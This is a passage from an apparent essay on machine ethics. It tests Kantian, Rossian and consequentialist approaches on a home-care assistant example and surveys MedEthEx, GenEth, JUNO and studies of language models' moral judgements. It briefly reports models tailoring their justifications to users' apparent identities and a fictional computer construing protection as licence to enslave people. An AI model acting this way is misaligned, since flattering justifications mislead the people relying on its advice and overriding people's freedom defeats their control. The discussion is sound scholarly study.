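| Hiding a medical risk from a carer | A patient has stopped a drug she needs | The relative who manages her care does not find out | Relatives start counting the pills themselves, so the maxim fails |
| Avoiding a quarrel | The news would upset the family | Peace at home | Unclear |

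Hiding the risk works only while the son takes silence to mean that nothing is wrong, and he would stop assuming that if he knew that assistants hide missed doses. The result for avoiding a quarrel depends on how families would react, since they might argue less or might argue about what the assistant was hiding. A theorem prover could check all of this reasoning without error, and it would still permit the silence under one true description and forbid it under another.

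Korsgaard's defence of lying to the murderer at the door also depends on redescribing the act. As Singh explains it, the maxim of lying to this murderer is really the maxim of lying to a liar, because he has to conceal who he is and what he plans. That description seems fair, but somebody had to think of it before Isabelle could prove anything about it.

A Kantian can reply that only the maxim the assistant really acts on counts. A person's maxim can be hard to find out, because people deceive themselves about their reasons. A machine is easier to investigate in one respect, since a tester can run it again with the facts changed. If the assistant stays silent even when the patient hasn't asked for privacy, her request wasn't the reason for its silence. If it speaks up whenever no quarrel is likely, it was probably avoiding quarrels. But the tester will only vary the facts they have thought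 of. This method also finds the maxim of a machine whose behavior is already settled, whereas a machine that guides itself by the universal law test must identify its maxim before it acts.

### Tailored maxims

An agent can also narrow a maxim until hardly anyone fits it. Singh gives the example "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money." If every John Doe did this, few lenders would notice and the lie would still work, so the maxim passes, although a lie by John Doe is no better than a lie by anyone else. Philosophers call this the tailoring objection. One answer is that a name is not morally relevant, but Singh accepts that someone would then have to define which circumstances are, and leaves this to future work.

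Olson avoids the problem by leaving circumstances out of maxims. Under the universal law, everyone who has the purpose does the act, so a borrower gains nothing by mentioning his name. This is a serious drawback in the home-care case, because the patient's request for secrecy is a circumstance. Without it, the assistant's maxim is "I will tell the son so that my patient takes her drug again", whether she begged the assistant to keep quiet or asked it to tell him. Olson agrees that context matters to moral reasoning and hopes to find a safe way to put it back.

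O'Neill answers that a maxim is the underlying principle of an act and leaves out the details of how the agent carries it out. A host who offers a visitor coffee may be acting on the principle of making visitors feel welcome. She would have offered tea if she had run out of coffee, so coffee isn't part of her maxim. Similarly, John Doe would still lie for money if his name were Richard, so his name isn't part of his maxim.

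Hooker and Kim have a similar idea in their requirement that a plan be as general as the agent's real reasons. If their ambulance driver claimed to use the siren only when heavy traffic would make him late for his boss, his plan would pass their test, because such occasions are so rare that the city would never crack down. His real, broader plan fails. If *C* stands for the agent's real reasons, and *C*′ is a narrower set of conditions, then

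$$C \Rightarrow A \text{ is the plan}, \quad C' \rightarrow C, \quad C \not\rightarrow C' \quad \text{together imply that} \quad C' \Rightarrow A \text{ is not the plan.}$$

This rules out the narrow description only if we already know that the broader one is the agent's own. Suppose a programmer writes a machine that lies only for customers called John Doe. The name is part of the machine's rule, and generalising the rule would misdescribe it. Hooker and Kim can answer this because they treat the programmer as the agent whose reasons count. The programmer presumably chose a rare name so that lenders wouldn't notice. If everyone with that reason built such a machine, lenders would notice, and the plan would fail. This answer works well for rules that a person wrote, but it is harder to apply to a neural network that has learned a narrow rule by accident, since nobody had a reason for choosing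 it.

### Knowing what belongs in a maxim

Herman's rules of moral salience apply before an agent has stated any maxim. They are neither duties nor steps in the universal law test. Children learn these rules when adults teach them that hitting hurts, or that other people rely on what they are told. Someone brought up this way sees that a plan involves deceiving a person, and knows that deception needs a justification, before she asks whether everyone could act as she intends. She would therefore include the deception in her maxim and leave out morally irrelevant details such as her name.

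An assistant with such training would notice that the patient has asked for secrecy, that she may be in danger, and that her son relies on it for news. It might then form the maxim "When a patient who understands the danger asks me not to tell the relative who relies on me, I will say nothing to him, so that she can decide about her own treatment." If all assistants did this, relatives would stop relying on them for news, but patients could still decide about their treatment, so the maxim passes. The rules of salience exclude descriptions that leave out the danger or the request, but the assistant would still have to find out whether this patient understands the danger.

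The rules can also be bad. Children in a slave-owning society may learn not to see that a slave can be wronged, and as adults they will test maxims that never mention the wrong. Herman thinks we can criticise such rules because they are supposed to express the idea that every person is an end. A designer who trained a network to notice morally relevant facts would need a similar standard to check what it had learned.

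Neither of the two logic programs can translate real situations into maxims, which Singh calls an open problem. Singh gives the example of an AI-operated drone deciding whether to bomb a weapons factory, when its data show that shrapnel would probably harm civilians in the hospital next door. The system needs a maxim that mentions the hospital as well as the factory, the war and the aim of ending it quickly. A maxim that left out the hospital would be equally true and much easier to justify, and the theorem prover could not detect the omission. Singh suggests that designers could write heuristics for what is morally close to an act, or train a system to learn maxims.

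Olson also assumes that somebody has specified the maxim properly. When Karli murders Jan, it is true that she "destroys a collection of cells", but so does anyone who scrubs a kitchen sink, so the test might well permit the murder under that description. Olson mentions Oedipus, who killed a stranger on the road without knowing the man was his father. Finding the right description probably takes moral intuition, so Olson concludes that the logic reduces how much intuition people have to build in but may not remove the need for it.

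A bad description can also make a harmless act look wrong. Some critics worry that Kant's test forbids a man to marry another man in order to share his life with him, since nobody would have children if all men did this. Singh reports that Kantians usually reply by restating the maxim so that it applies when the agent loves someone, not when the agent is a man. This rewording requires knowing that people generally marry for love. But on the practical reading even the original wording seems to pass, because men who married each other could still spend their lives together. A program that used the practical reading would avoid this mistake without any information about love.

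### Strict, flexible or unpredictable

Even a machine with the right maxim has to apply words such as "harm" and "consent". Arvan argues in *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics* that every current way of giving moral terms to a machine will make its interpretation of them too strict, too flexible or too unpredictable.

If programmers fix the meaning of a term, the machine will apply it in cases where no sensible person would. Arvan imagines a programmer who, to be safe, defines Kant's humanity formula as a ban on physically damaging anyone who isn't damaging someone else. A robot with this rule could not drag a man off a collapsing bridge if doing so would bruise him. The programmer could add an exception for rescues, but people do not agree on a complete list of exceptions to any moral rule.

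If programmers let the machine choose between interpretations, it may find a loophole. Philosophers have read respect for humanity as requiring a person's actual consent, consent they could give, or agreement they would reach if they were rational and impartial. An assistant that could switch between these readings might respect a patient's refusal one day and override it the next because a rational patient would have agreed. Arvan gives the example of the computer in the film *I, Robot*, which interprets its duty to protect people from harm as permission to enslave them. Banning coercion outright would make the machine too strict again, since Arvan thinks temporary coercion might be justified if it were the only way to prevent a nuclear war.

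If programmers instead let the machine learn what the terms mean from human behaviour, it may pick up people's cruelty as well as their kindness, and nobody can predict how it will treat a new case. Arvan thinks people avoid all three faults by imagining how different futures would feel to themselves and others, and by continually renegotiating what moral words mean. He proposes building similar capacities into machines.

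The three faults are real, but a designer can use more than one of the methods that produce them. Some AI companies, for example, combine a few fixed prohibitions with trained judgement. They accept some strictness where a mistake would be disastrous and some unpredictability elsewhere. Arvan is right that no agreed rulebook sets the correct balance. Nurses don't have one either, and hospitals deal with this partly by telling them when to ask a colleague. A machine could also ask for help, provided it can recognise a doubtful case.

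### Can duties conflict?

Once the assistant has described the situation, it may seem to have a duty to keep the patient's secret and another to protect her health. Kant denied that duties can conflict. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he argues that a duty makes an act necessary, and that two opposite acts cannot both be necessary. The *grounds* of duty can conflict, however. These are considerations that would each create a duty if nothing stood against them. When they conflict, the stronger ground prevails and the weaker one creates no duty.

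This removes the contradiction but leaves the practical problem, since Kant gives no method for measuring the strength of a ground. A program that contained both grounds would still need a way to determine which one prevails when a patient stops taking a heart drug.

Kant's theory helps with many everyday cases because imperfect duties leave latitude in how to fulfil them. The assistant can protect the patient's health in several ways, such as urging her to see her doctor, and most of them don't break her confidence. If the duty to keep a confidence is perfect and the duty to help is imperfect, the assistant can usually fulfil both by choosing a form of help that keeps the secret. Kant adds that latitude only allows one duty to limit another, as when somebody helps their parents before they help strangers. It doesn't permit anyone to ignore an imperfect duty when it is inconvenient.

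Latitude doesn't resolve the conflict when both grounds concern a definite act. Suppose the assistant promised the son when he installed it to report missed doses, and has now promised his mother not to. It can't keep both promises. A careful designer would prevent the assistant from making the second promise, but a patient may reasonably believe that it has promised her something when it only said "I understand".

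Ross would say that the assistant has two prima facie duties here and that one overrides the other. The overridden duty still has some force afterwards, unlike the weaker ground in Kant's account. Someone who rightly breaks a promise should regret it and try to make it up to the person they let down. A program based on Ross's theory should therefore record the duties it has overridden, so that the assistant can, for example, admit to the patient that it told her son.

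Ross relied on people's considered judgement of the particular case to decide which duty is weightier. Hooker and Kim quote his view that the moral convictions of thoughtful, well-educated people are to ethics what observations are to natural science. If he is right, a machine might learn how duties rank by studying the verdicts of experts.

### MedEthEx

Anderson, Anderson and Armen built a program called MedEthEx on this idea. It covers one kind of dilemma, in which a competent adult has refused a treatment and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The health worker has prima facie duties to avoid harming the patient, to do her good, and to respect her autonomy. For each option, somebody scores each duty from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction.

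Under this scheme, there were 18 possible cases in which one option was better than the other. The Andersons gave the program four of them, with the answers they took to be the consensus of medical ethicists. The program reversed the two options in each case to produce four incorrect examples. It started with a rule that any option beats any other, then added conditions until the rule fitted the correct examples and excluded the incorrect ones. The resulting principle was that a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal if the decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would involve any harm or a severe loss of benefit.

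The same principle guides EthEl, the Andersons' program that reminds elderly patients to take their medicine and decides when to notify an overseer. In the case that Hooker and Kim dispute, the drug would only make the patient slightly more comfortable, and the two options have these scores.

| Option | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify the overseer | 0 | +1 | −2 |
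| Don't notify | 0 | −1 | +2 |

Accepting the refusal does no harm and loses only a small benefit, so neither of the principle's alternatives applies, and EthEl should not notify anyone. Missing a heart drug may do harm, so the answer in that case depends on whether the patient's refusal is fully autonomous. The Andersons require that she understand her situation and be reasonably free of outside pressures, such as lack of money, and inner ones, such as pain or irrational fear. EthEl should notify the overseer if the patient stopped the drug because she misread the leaflet, but not if she understood it and decided that the side effects weren't worth it.

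The learned principle gave the accepted answer in all 14 remaining cases, and the Andersons believed that nobody had stated it before. A person can read it and argue with it, which is an advantage over a neural network. But the test was limited, because people had already reduced each case to a few small numbers. With MedEthEx, the user answers questions about the patient and the program converts the answers into scores. With EthEl, a doctor enters how much harm a missed dose could do and how soon. Neither program can detect that a patient is frightened or has misunderstood a leaflet.

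The method has one way of revealing that a description is incomplete. None of the three duties mentions confidentiality, so two cases could have identical scores even though only one patient has asked for secrecy. If ethicists judged the two cases differently, no principle could fit both verdicts, and the designers would know that they needed another duty or a finer scale. The Andersons allow for such additions. The check works only if the ethicists judge the full stories, because they could not learn of the request for secrecy from the scores alone.

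Hooker and Kim object to relying on ethicists' intuitions. They cite experiments in which irrelevant features of a situation changed people's moral intuitions, and a review that they take to show that professional ethicists do no better. They acknowledge in a footnote that the review compares ethicists' beliefs with their behaviour and does not test their intuitions, so the evidence about professionals is indirect. Their more damaging objection is that a machine may be unable to follow the Andersons' rule against making decisions on which ethicists disagree, because doing nothing may be one of the disputed options. For example, the home-care assistant can't stay neutral by saying nothing to the son, because his mother asked it to say nothing.

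### GenEth

The Andersons later built GenEth, which applies the same kind of learning to any field for which ethicists can supply cases. According to Arvan, it uses a list of ethically relevant features, duties to increase or reduce them, and pairs of actions that ethicists have ranked. In a test of 24 multiple-choice questions, GenEth's answers agreed with those of five ethicists 88 per cent of the time.

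One of its principles tells a car when to take control from the driver. GenEth compares two actions by subtracting the scores of one from the scores of the other. In the version that Arvan prints, an action is preferable if it meets any one of these conditions:

- It is at least one point better at staying in lane.
- It is at least one point better at preventing a collision.
- It is at least one point better at preventing imminent harm.
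- It is at least one point better at keeping to the speed limit, and no more than one point worse at preventing imminent harm.
- It is no more than one point worse at staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit or preventing imminent harm.

Suppose the car can avoid a collision only by leaving its lane. Swerving scores −1 for staying in lane and +1 for preventing a collision, while carrying on scores +1 and −1. Under the principle as printed, swerving is preferable to carrying on because it is two points better at preventing a collision, but carrying on is also preferable to swerving because it is two points better at staying in lane. A learning program that has to fit all its examples would have dropped one of these conditions if an example had contradicted it, so the two duties probably never conflicted in this way in the training cases. A principle learned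 from cases can rank only the duties that conflict in those cases, so this one can't settle the car's choice.

Arvan notes that the ethicists' cases were simple, such as a bale of hay in the road, and that agreement on easy cases proves little. He also objects to counting agreements, because a machine that agreed with us 99 per cent of the time would still be unacceptable if its remaining decisions were atrocious. In his example, two families who are friends are driving side by side. GenEth could prevent a pile-up that may kill six people by steering one family's car into the other, which would kill three children. He thinks GenEth would almost certainly do this, and that many people would be horrified, partly because the program gives no weight to friendship or to the careless driver who caused the danger. The printed principle doesn't clearly support his prediction, because it ranks staying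 in lane and steering into the other car each above the other. But a car with such a contradictory ranking is hardly safer in an emergency than one with a bad ranking.

### Switching rules by context

Designers can also write different ethical settings for different situations and let the machine switch between them. In *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues attach a logical formula called a guard to each group of settings. When the guard is true, the program updates its values or its information about who is affected, then reasons with the new settings.

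The simplest example is a house that saves energy by turning off lights. Having the lights off is always worth 1 point. Poor visibility subtracts 10 points during the day and evening, but nothing at night, when people are asleep. In the evening, turning off a light would score 1 − 10 = −9, so the house leaves it on. At night it would score 1, so the house turns the light off. It also turns the light off during the day, because people can see without it.

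Dennis and colleagues built JUNO, a working system that can switch settings for a utilitarian program or for Lindner and Bentzen's version of the humanity formula. In the second case, a guard condition can change what counts as harming someone, so that waking the residents affects them badly at night, for instance. The team also uses model checking, which searches a program's possible states for violations of a stated requirement, to confirm that every context respects the values that matter most to the people involved. This is a stronger guarantee than anyone can give for a neural network, but it covers only the contexts and requirements someone has written.

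The general scheme does not specify what to do when two contexts apply at once and disagree. JUNO avoids the problem by requiring that contexts that could occur together never give different values to the same thing. Suppose a designer gives telling the son a value of −5 when the patient has asked for secrecy, and +20 when her life is in danger. Both conditions can be true at once, so JUNO would not accept these settings. The designer would have to settle the conflict in advance by rewriting the guards, for example by limiting the −5 to cases where her life is not in danger. If ten yes-or-no facts could each affect the value of telling him, the designer would have up to 1,024 combinations to consider.

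JUNO also counts a fact as false if it isn't in the program's set of beliefs. This is sensible for lights, since a sensor can report whether it is dark. But if no component has recorded that the patient is confused, the guard for confused patients stays off, and the assistant treats her refusal as the decision of someone who understands it. Dennis and colleagues assume that another part of the system collects the relevant facts, and that users help to write the settings. The people who write the guards therefore decide which facts matter, and the sensors have to detect them.

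### Exceptions, wording and unmarked facts

Language models can read a description that nobody has turned into scores or guards, so researchers have tested how well they handle exceptions and different descriptions of the same case. In *When to Make Exceptions* (2022), Jin and colleagues asked language models to predict when people would think it acceptable to break a rule, such as the rule against jumping a queue. Most of us would let a customer go to the front to ask for a missing spoon, but not to order a meal. A model led through questions based on theories of how people reason about rules scored about six points higher than the other models. That result is now mainly of historical interest, but it showed that a model could predict some exceptions nobody had listed for it when given questions the researchers had to supply.

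*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports a more basic problem. The researchers gave language models and people the same moral dilemmas and varied the wording of the question. Most of the models, unlike the people, were biased towards answering "no", so rewording the question could reverse their advice. A model with this bias might answer "no" when asked whether the assistant should tell the son, and "no" again when asked whether it should keep quiet. The models also had a stronger preference for inaction than people did. By comparing versions of models, the researchers traced both biases to the training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

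No moral theory could justify the reversal, because the options and their effects were the same under both wordings. The three maxims for the assistant's silence are different, because they mention different facts about the case. Newer models may not have this bias, and a developer can easily check for it by asking every question both ways and sending contradictory answers to a person. The check wouldn't reveal a model that gives the same bad answer both times.

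Describing an act well also requires picking out the facts that matter when nobody has pointed to them. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compared six leading language models with ordinary people and professional philosophers on this skill. On standard moral scenarios, the models generally did better than the ordinary people. On new scenarios that mixed the morally relevant facts with irrelevant details, several of the models did significantly worse than the ordinary people. Developers have since replaced those models, so the gap may have narrowed. But the result suggests that models score well on standard scenarios partly because the people who wrote the scenarios had already picked out the relevant facts.

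A home-care assistant would face conversations much messier than either kind of scenario. In a week, the patient might talk about her neighbour's cat, a television series and the price of heating, and mention once that she feels much better without "all those tablets". A realistic test would give a model the whole week's conversation, without asking a moral question, and record whether it picked out that remark. To measure how often the model raised false alarms, testers would also need weeks in which a similar remark was harmless because her doctor had changed the prescription.

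## Whether the theories capture the moral intuitions they try to systematise

Even if the home-care assistant described each case well, predicted effects accurately and applied its theory without error, its verdicts might seem wrong to nearly everyone. Whether the theory or the people judging it would be at fault depends on how much authority moral intuitions have.

### Should theories fit intuitions?

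In *Engineering Moral Machines*, Fisher, List and colleagues describe moral theories as attempts to deduce our moral intuitions from principles that explain them. Rawls gave the best-known account of how to do this. We start from considered judgements, the moral opinions we hold when calm, well informed and with nothing to gain. We then look for principles that imply them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, we revise whichever we have less reason to keep, and continue until they fit. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium.

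For example, a nurse may be sure that she should keep patients' secrets, and accept the principle that she should prevent serious harm. The two clash when a patient tells her in confidence that he has stopped taking a heart drug. She could limit the principle to harm the patient hasn't knowingly accepted, or decide that her view about secrets came from cases where little was at stake. Either way, she has to test the revision on other cases before relying on it.

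Theorists usually assume that whoever applies a theory already has considered judgements. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, point out that a machine has none unless somebody supplies them. They mention the "Cake or Death" problem, in which an agent doesn't know whether it is ethical to kill people or to bake them a cake. Today's language models have learned enough from human writing to answer this correctly, but reflective equilibrium also requires their judgements and principles to fit together. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites studies in which models' concrete judgements departed from their stated principles, and in which models changed their justifications to suit the user's apparent identity.

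Other philosophers think we should often give up intuitions that conflict with a theory. The utilitarian Peter Singer argued in a 2005 article that many intuitions are left over from our evolutionary past, so matching them doesn't count in a theory's favour. His main evidence came from the psychologist Joshua Greene, who compared two dilemmas. In the trolley problem, you can divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. In the footbridge dilemma, you can save the five only by pushing a large man in front of the trolley. Most people would divert the trolley but not push the man. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl, 2025) summarises Greene's view that deontological judgements, which appeal to duties and rights, come from emotion, while utilitarian ones come from cooler, more deliberate thinking. It also gives the philosopher Frances Kamm's reply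 that activity in "emotional" parts of the brain does not make a judgement worse.

Kamm's reply seems right, since fear is an emotion but is often a good guide to danger. Singer also needs some intuitions, such as that five deaths are worse than one. He suggests that this one comes from reason, but a Kantian could say the same about the intuition that nobody may use a person's body to stop a trolley.

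A compromise is to keep intuitions but correct them for error. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* describes a transplant surgeon who was woken at 3 a.m. and had a few minutes to decide which patient would get a kidney. It proposes using AI to predict what people would judge if they were informed, rational and impartial. This would remove mistakes caused by tiredness or favouritism, but it is less helpful where people disagree about what counts as a mistake. In surveys for the project, many people said that transplant centres should consider a patient's record of violent crime, though most centres do not. Someone has to decide whether this view is a moral insight or a prejudice before a program can correct for it.

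### The surgeon and the football match

In the standard counterexample to act utilitarianism, a surgeon has five patients who will die without transplants, and a healthy visitor has all the organs they need. The surgeon could save the five by secretly killing the visitor, and act utilitarianism seems to require it.

Utilitarians often reply that the killing would not produce the best outcome. Suppose it would save a net four lives, but there is a 1 per cent chance that somebody finds out and the scandal frightens enough people away from hospitals to cause 500 deaths. The expected loss from scandal is then five lives, which is more than the four gained, so the killing is wrong. The reply is even stronger for a machine. If the same program ran in 1,000 hospitals and killed one visitor in each, with an independent 1 per cent chance of discovery each time, the chance that at least one killing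 was discovered would be over 99.99 per cent.

Critics can stipulate that nobody will ever find out about the killing. Rule consequentialists answer that a rule permitting such killings would have terrible effects if people generally accepted it. Hare would say that our horror at the killing is a valuable disposition because it suits the cases we actually meet, so it is no evidence about a case we will never meet. Smart was prepared to accept that utilitarianism could require dreadful acts in sufficiently strange circumstances.

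The replies about scandals and rules reach the verdict most people want, but they explain it oddly. The visitor would complain that the surgeon killed him, which has little to do with hospital attendance. If a theory is supposed to explain our intuitions as well as match them, the fit is still poor.

Fisher and colleagues quote an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon that doesn't depend on secrecy. Jones is trapped under equipment in a television transmitter room and is receiving very painful shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes, but waiting would leave him in pain for an hour. A utilitarian can give his pain a very high value, but the match has a very large audience, and enough small losses will outweigh any fixed value, as the shareholders' gains did in Hooker and Kim's case of the innocent manager. Jones is certain to be protected only if the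 value function never lets small disappointments add up to his agony, however many there are, and such a function does not simply add values together.

### Tennis on Sunday mornings

The universal law test has the opposite problem, because it seems to forbid acts that harm nobody. Suppose a woman plays tennis on Sunday mornings because the courts are free then. If everyone did this, the courts would be full and she couldn't play. On the practical reading, her maxim fails the test, but she has plainly done nothing wrong.

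The usual answer is that we have misstated her maxim. She would switch to Tuesdays if the courts were free then instead, so her real principle is to play when the courts are free. If everyone acted on that, players would spread out over the week, and she could still play. The answer works, but it relies on our already knowing that the tennis is innocent and looking for a description of it that passes the test. The John Doe maxim needed a similar repair, but in that case because the test permitted something wrong.

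A home-care assistant could easily run into the same problem. Suppose it plans to call the pharmacy at 2 p.m. because the line is quiet then. A program that tested this maxim literally would refuse to call, because the line would be busy if everyone called at 2 p.m. Here, though, the test might accidentally be useful, because if a company installs the same assistant in every home in a town, they may really all call at that time.

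### Turning any verdict into a ranking

A consequentialist who is troubled by the surgeon case can change how they value outcomes instead of defending the killing. The philosophers James Dreier and Douglas Portmore have argued that almost any moral theory can be rewritten as an instruction to bring about the highest-ranked outcome. This is called consequentialising, and it involves starting with the theory's verdicts and ranking outcomes so that the acts it permits lead to the highest-ranked ones.

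For the surgeon, we could count survivors and subtract 10 for each killing. Killing the visitor then scores 5 − 10 = −5, while leaving him alone scores 1. But suppose the surgeon could prevent two other surgeons from each killing a patient by killing one person himself. If everyone's killings count equally, he should do it, because one killing is better than two. Most people who object to the original killing would object to this one too. The ranking therefore has to differ from agent to agent. For an agent *a*, it might be

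$$V_a(o) = \text{survivors in } o \;-\; 10 \times \text{killings by } a \text{ in } o$$

Each surgeon now has most reason to avoid killing anyone *himself*. This is the verdict a Kantian wants, although the surgeon is still maximising something.

Campbell Brown argued in a 2011 article that some theories cannot be rewritten as consequentialist, because a consequentialist theory's verdicts must meet certain conditions. One condition is that the ranking is the same for every agent, which excludes the formula above. Dreier and Portmore allow rankings to differ between agents, so this is partly a dispute about what "consequentialism" should mean. Another condition is that some act is always permissible. This excludes a theory that says someone who has made two incompatible promises will do wrong whatever she does, because when a finite list of acts is ranked, at least one comes top or ties for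 top and is therefore permissible.

Brown also requires verdicts in different situations to be consistent with a single ranking. An example adapted from the economist Amartya Sen shows how verdicts can fail this requirement. A polite guest never takes the largest slice of cake. If the plate holds a small slice and a medium one, she must leave the medium one, but she may take it if somebody adds a large slice. The small slice therefore ranks above the medium one in the first situation but not in the second, so no fixed ranking of slices gives both verdicts.

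We can preserve the ranking by counting "taking the largest slice" as a different outcome from taking the same slice when a larger one is there. Fisher and colleagues warn against doing this freely. If a designer may build any feature of the context into the outcome, almost every theory can be consequentialised, but doing so no longer helps anyone program a machine. They describe an alternative, which Christian List developed with Franz Dietrich, where the designer specifies which properties of an act matter in each context and then ranks sets of those properties. The properties can include how the act relates to the other options, such as being the largest slice. This keeps the disagreement between theories visible, because a consequentialist allows only properties of the consequences.

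Consequentialising therefore protects consequentialism from counterexamples but makes it much less informative. A value function with separate adjustments for surgeons, football matches and cake can match our verdicts on all three, but it doesn't explain why the surgeon should not kill. We also can't use it to judge a new kind of case until somebody supplies the verdict. The same is true of the reward models that companies train on people's preferences. Training a language model to score well on a reward model doesn't make it a utilitarian, since the people who supplied the preferences could all have been Kantians.

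### What people do when they ask "What if everyone did that?"

If theories try to systematise intuitions, it matters how people arrive at their verdicts. *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people use something like the universal law test in "threshold problems", where an act harms nobody if a few people do it but harms everyone if many do.

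In their main story, 20 people are fishing on a lake when a more powerful hook becomes available. Nothing bad happens if fewer than three of them use it, but the fish will die out if more than seven do. John wants to use it. In one version, nobody else is interested. In the other, everyone else would like to use the hook but has decided not to, out of concern for the fish. In both, John knows that nobody else will use the hook, so he will do no harm by using it, and no rule forbids it. Of 608 participants, 76 per cent thought it acceptable for John to use the hook when nobody else was interested, but only 44 per cent did when everyone else was.

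Levine and colleagues explain the difference by a question people seem to ask, which is what would happen if everyone *felt free* to do the same. The wording matters. If everyone became a dentist, society would collapse, so a literal test would forbid dentistry. But everyone already feels free to become a dentist, and few people want to. In the formal model, *U*(*n*) is how well things go for the group if *n* people act, and *n*ᵢ is the number who would act if they felt free to. The probability of judging the act acceptable is

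$$P(\text{acceptable}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\tau\,(U(0) - U(n_i)) + \beta}}$$

where τ sets how strongly the difference in outcomes affects the judgement, and β captures a general leaning towards approval or disapproval. Levine and colleagues compared this model with four others.

| Model | What decides whether John may use the hook | As more people are interested |
|---|---|---|
| Universalisation | What would happen if everyone interested used it | Approval drops when interest passes the threshold |
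| Outcome | What John's own use will actually do | No change |
| Pessimistic outcome | What his use would add if everyone interested used it too | Approval is lowest around the threshold, then recovers |
| Rule | Whether a rule forbids it | No change |
| Norm | How many others think it wrong | Approval may fall, wherever the threshold is |

The norm model could explain the first result, since people who decline to use a hook they want may seem to disapprove of using it. The researchers therefore changed only the facts about the lake, and kept the same the others' interest in the hook and their refusal to use it. The norm model predicts no difference between the two cases, but 51 per cent of participants approved of John's using the hook when the fish could die out, and 93 per cent did when no amount of fishing would harm the fish.

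These averages hide a lot of disagreement. In a later experiment, each participant judged the case with six different levels of interest. John's act was acceptable every time to 55 per cent of them and never to 18 per cent. Only 27 per cent changed their answers, and approval fell mainly at the threshold. The researchers had excluded half of the 700 people they recruited for failing comprehension questions. So universalising is a real pattern in human judgement, but most people in this experiment did not show it. Children aged 4 to 11 showed a weaker version of the pattern when judging a story about taking stones from a path. About 79 per cent gave the same answer whether or not the other children wanted stones, 14 per cent changed in the expected direction and 6 per cent in the opposite one.

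In another experiment, John runs a tour boat, and a new motor oil would raise his profits. If everyone used the oil, the fish would die, which would ruin the fishermen but not harm John's business. His maxim passes the practical reading of Kant's universal law test, because the oil would still achieve his purpose if everyone used it. Yet approval was again lower when the fishermen were interested in the oil (42 per cent) than when they were not (71 per cent). People who universalise seem to care about what would happen to everyone, which is closer to rule consequentialism than to Kant.

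This also explains why nobody objects to the Sunday tennis player. If everyone who wanted to play felt free to turn up, some would have to wait, but the town would still be better off than if nobody played. People's own version of the test permits the tennis as it stands, while the practical reading permits it only after redescribing it. Contractualists, who base morality on what people could agree to, can also cite this evidence. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* interprets "What if everybody did that?" as a way to work out what all of us could accept. The lake experiments don't show which explanation is right.

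### Which theory do language models' verdicts fit?

Researchers have put similar questions to language models, mostly using trolley problems. Pfeffer and colleagues posed each dilemma 1,000 times to two OpenAI models. GPT-4o answered at once, while o1-mini was designed to reason before answering. The table shows the percentage of times each model gave each reply.

| Question | Model | Yes | No | Evaded or refused |
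|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divert the trolley? | GPT-4o | 41.5 | 30.7 | 27.8 |
| Divert the trolley? | o1-mini | 99.2 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Push the man? | GPT-4o | 0.0 | 89.0 | 11.0 |
| Push the man? | o1-mini | 40.1 | 19.4 | 40.5 |

The change seems to fit Greene's theory, since the model that reasoned more was more utilitarian. But the two models also differed in their training, so the reasoning may not be the cause. Pfeffer and colleagues used one wording per dilemma and say that their result needs much wider testing. Both models are now old, but the result still shows that a company can considerably change an assistant's moral advice by releasing a new version, without announcing or even intending the change.

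Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, studied the reasons models give rather than their verdicts. They wrote 640 cases in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups, and varied the groups' size, age, sex, fitness and social status. They used another model to sort the reasons into 16 types, half of them consequentialist, such as saving the most lives, and half deontological, such as treating everyone equally. The models gave mostly deontological reasons when they reasoned before deciding, and more consequentialist ones when they decided first and then explained.

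The models also gave more consequentialist reasons when the groups differed in size. This is partly due to the design of the cases, because nobody can appeal to saving more lives when both groups have the same number of people. The way the reasons are sorted is also debatable. "Save the vulnerable" is counted as deontological, but someone might save a child because she has more years to live, which is a consequentialist reason. Even so, a machine that applied one theory throughout should give the same kind of reason whether it is asked before or after its decision.

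Models can do better when told which theory to use. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) cites 2024 research in which models followed deontology or utilitarianism when given instructions specific to that theory. Their mixed reasons in trolley cases therefore don't show that they can't apply either theory. People also mix theories, so we could expect a model trained on their writing to do the same.

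It is also unclear which human answer a model should match. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* compares models' answers with those from a study of Persian-speaking students, in which 27 per cent would push the man, 34 per cent would flip a switch and 39 per cent would do nothing. ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet both chose the switch, but no answer would have matched most of the students.

Even where people broadly agree, a model can put acts in the right order and still misjudge how good or bad they are. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a comparison of two older OpenAI models with 940 people on 60 situations. The models' ratings correlated highly with people's but differed clearly in 52 of the 60. They tended to rate good acts as better, and bad acts as worse, than people did. If a utilitarian program took its values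 from a model that exaggerated some harms more than others, the exaggeration could reverse its verdict, because an expected-utility calculation depends on how *much* worse one outcome is than another.

### Rating the machine against the ethicist

Another way to measure fit is to ask people which advice they find better, as Danica Dillion and colleagues did in a study published in 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than Appiah's, but there was no significant difference in nuance. When the study was still a preprint, Scientific American reported the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's warning to take such findings with a grain of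 salt.

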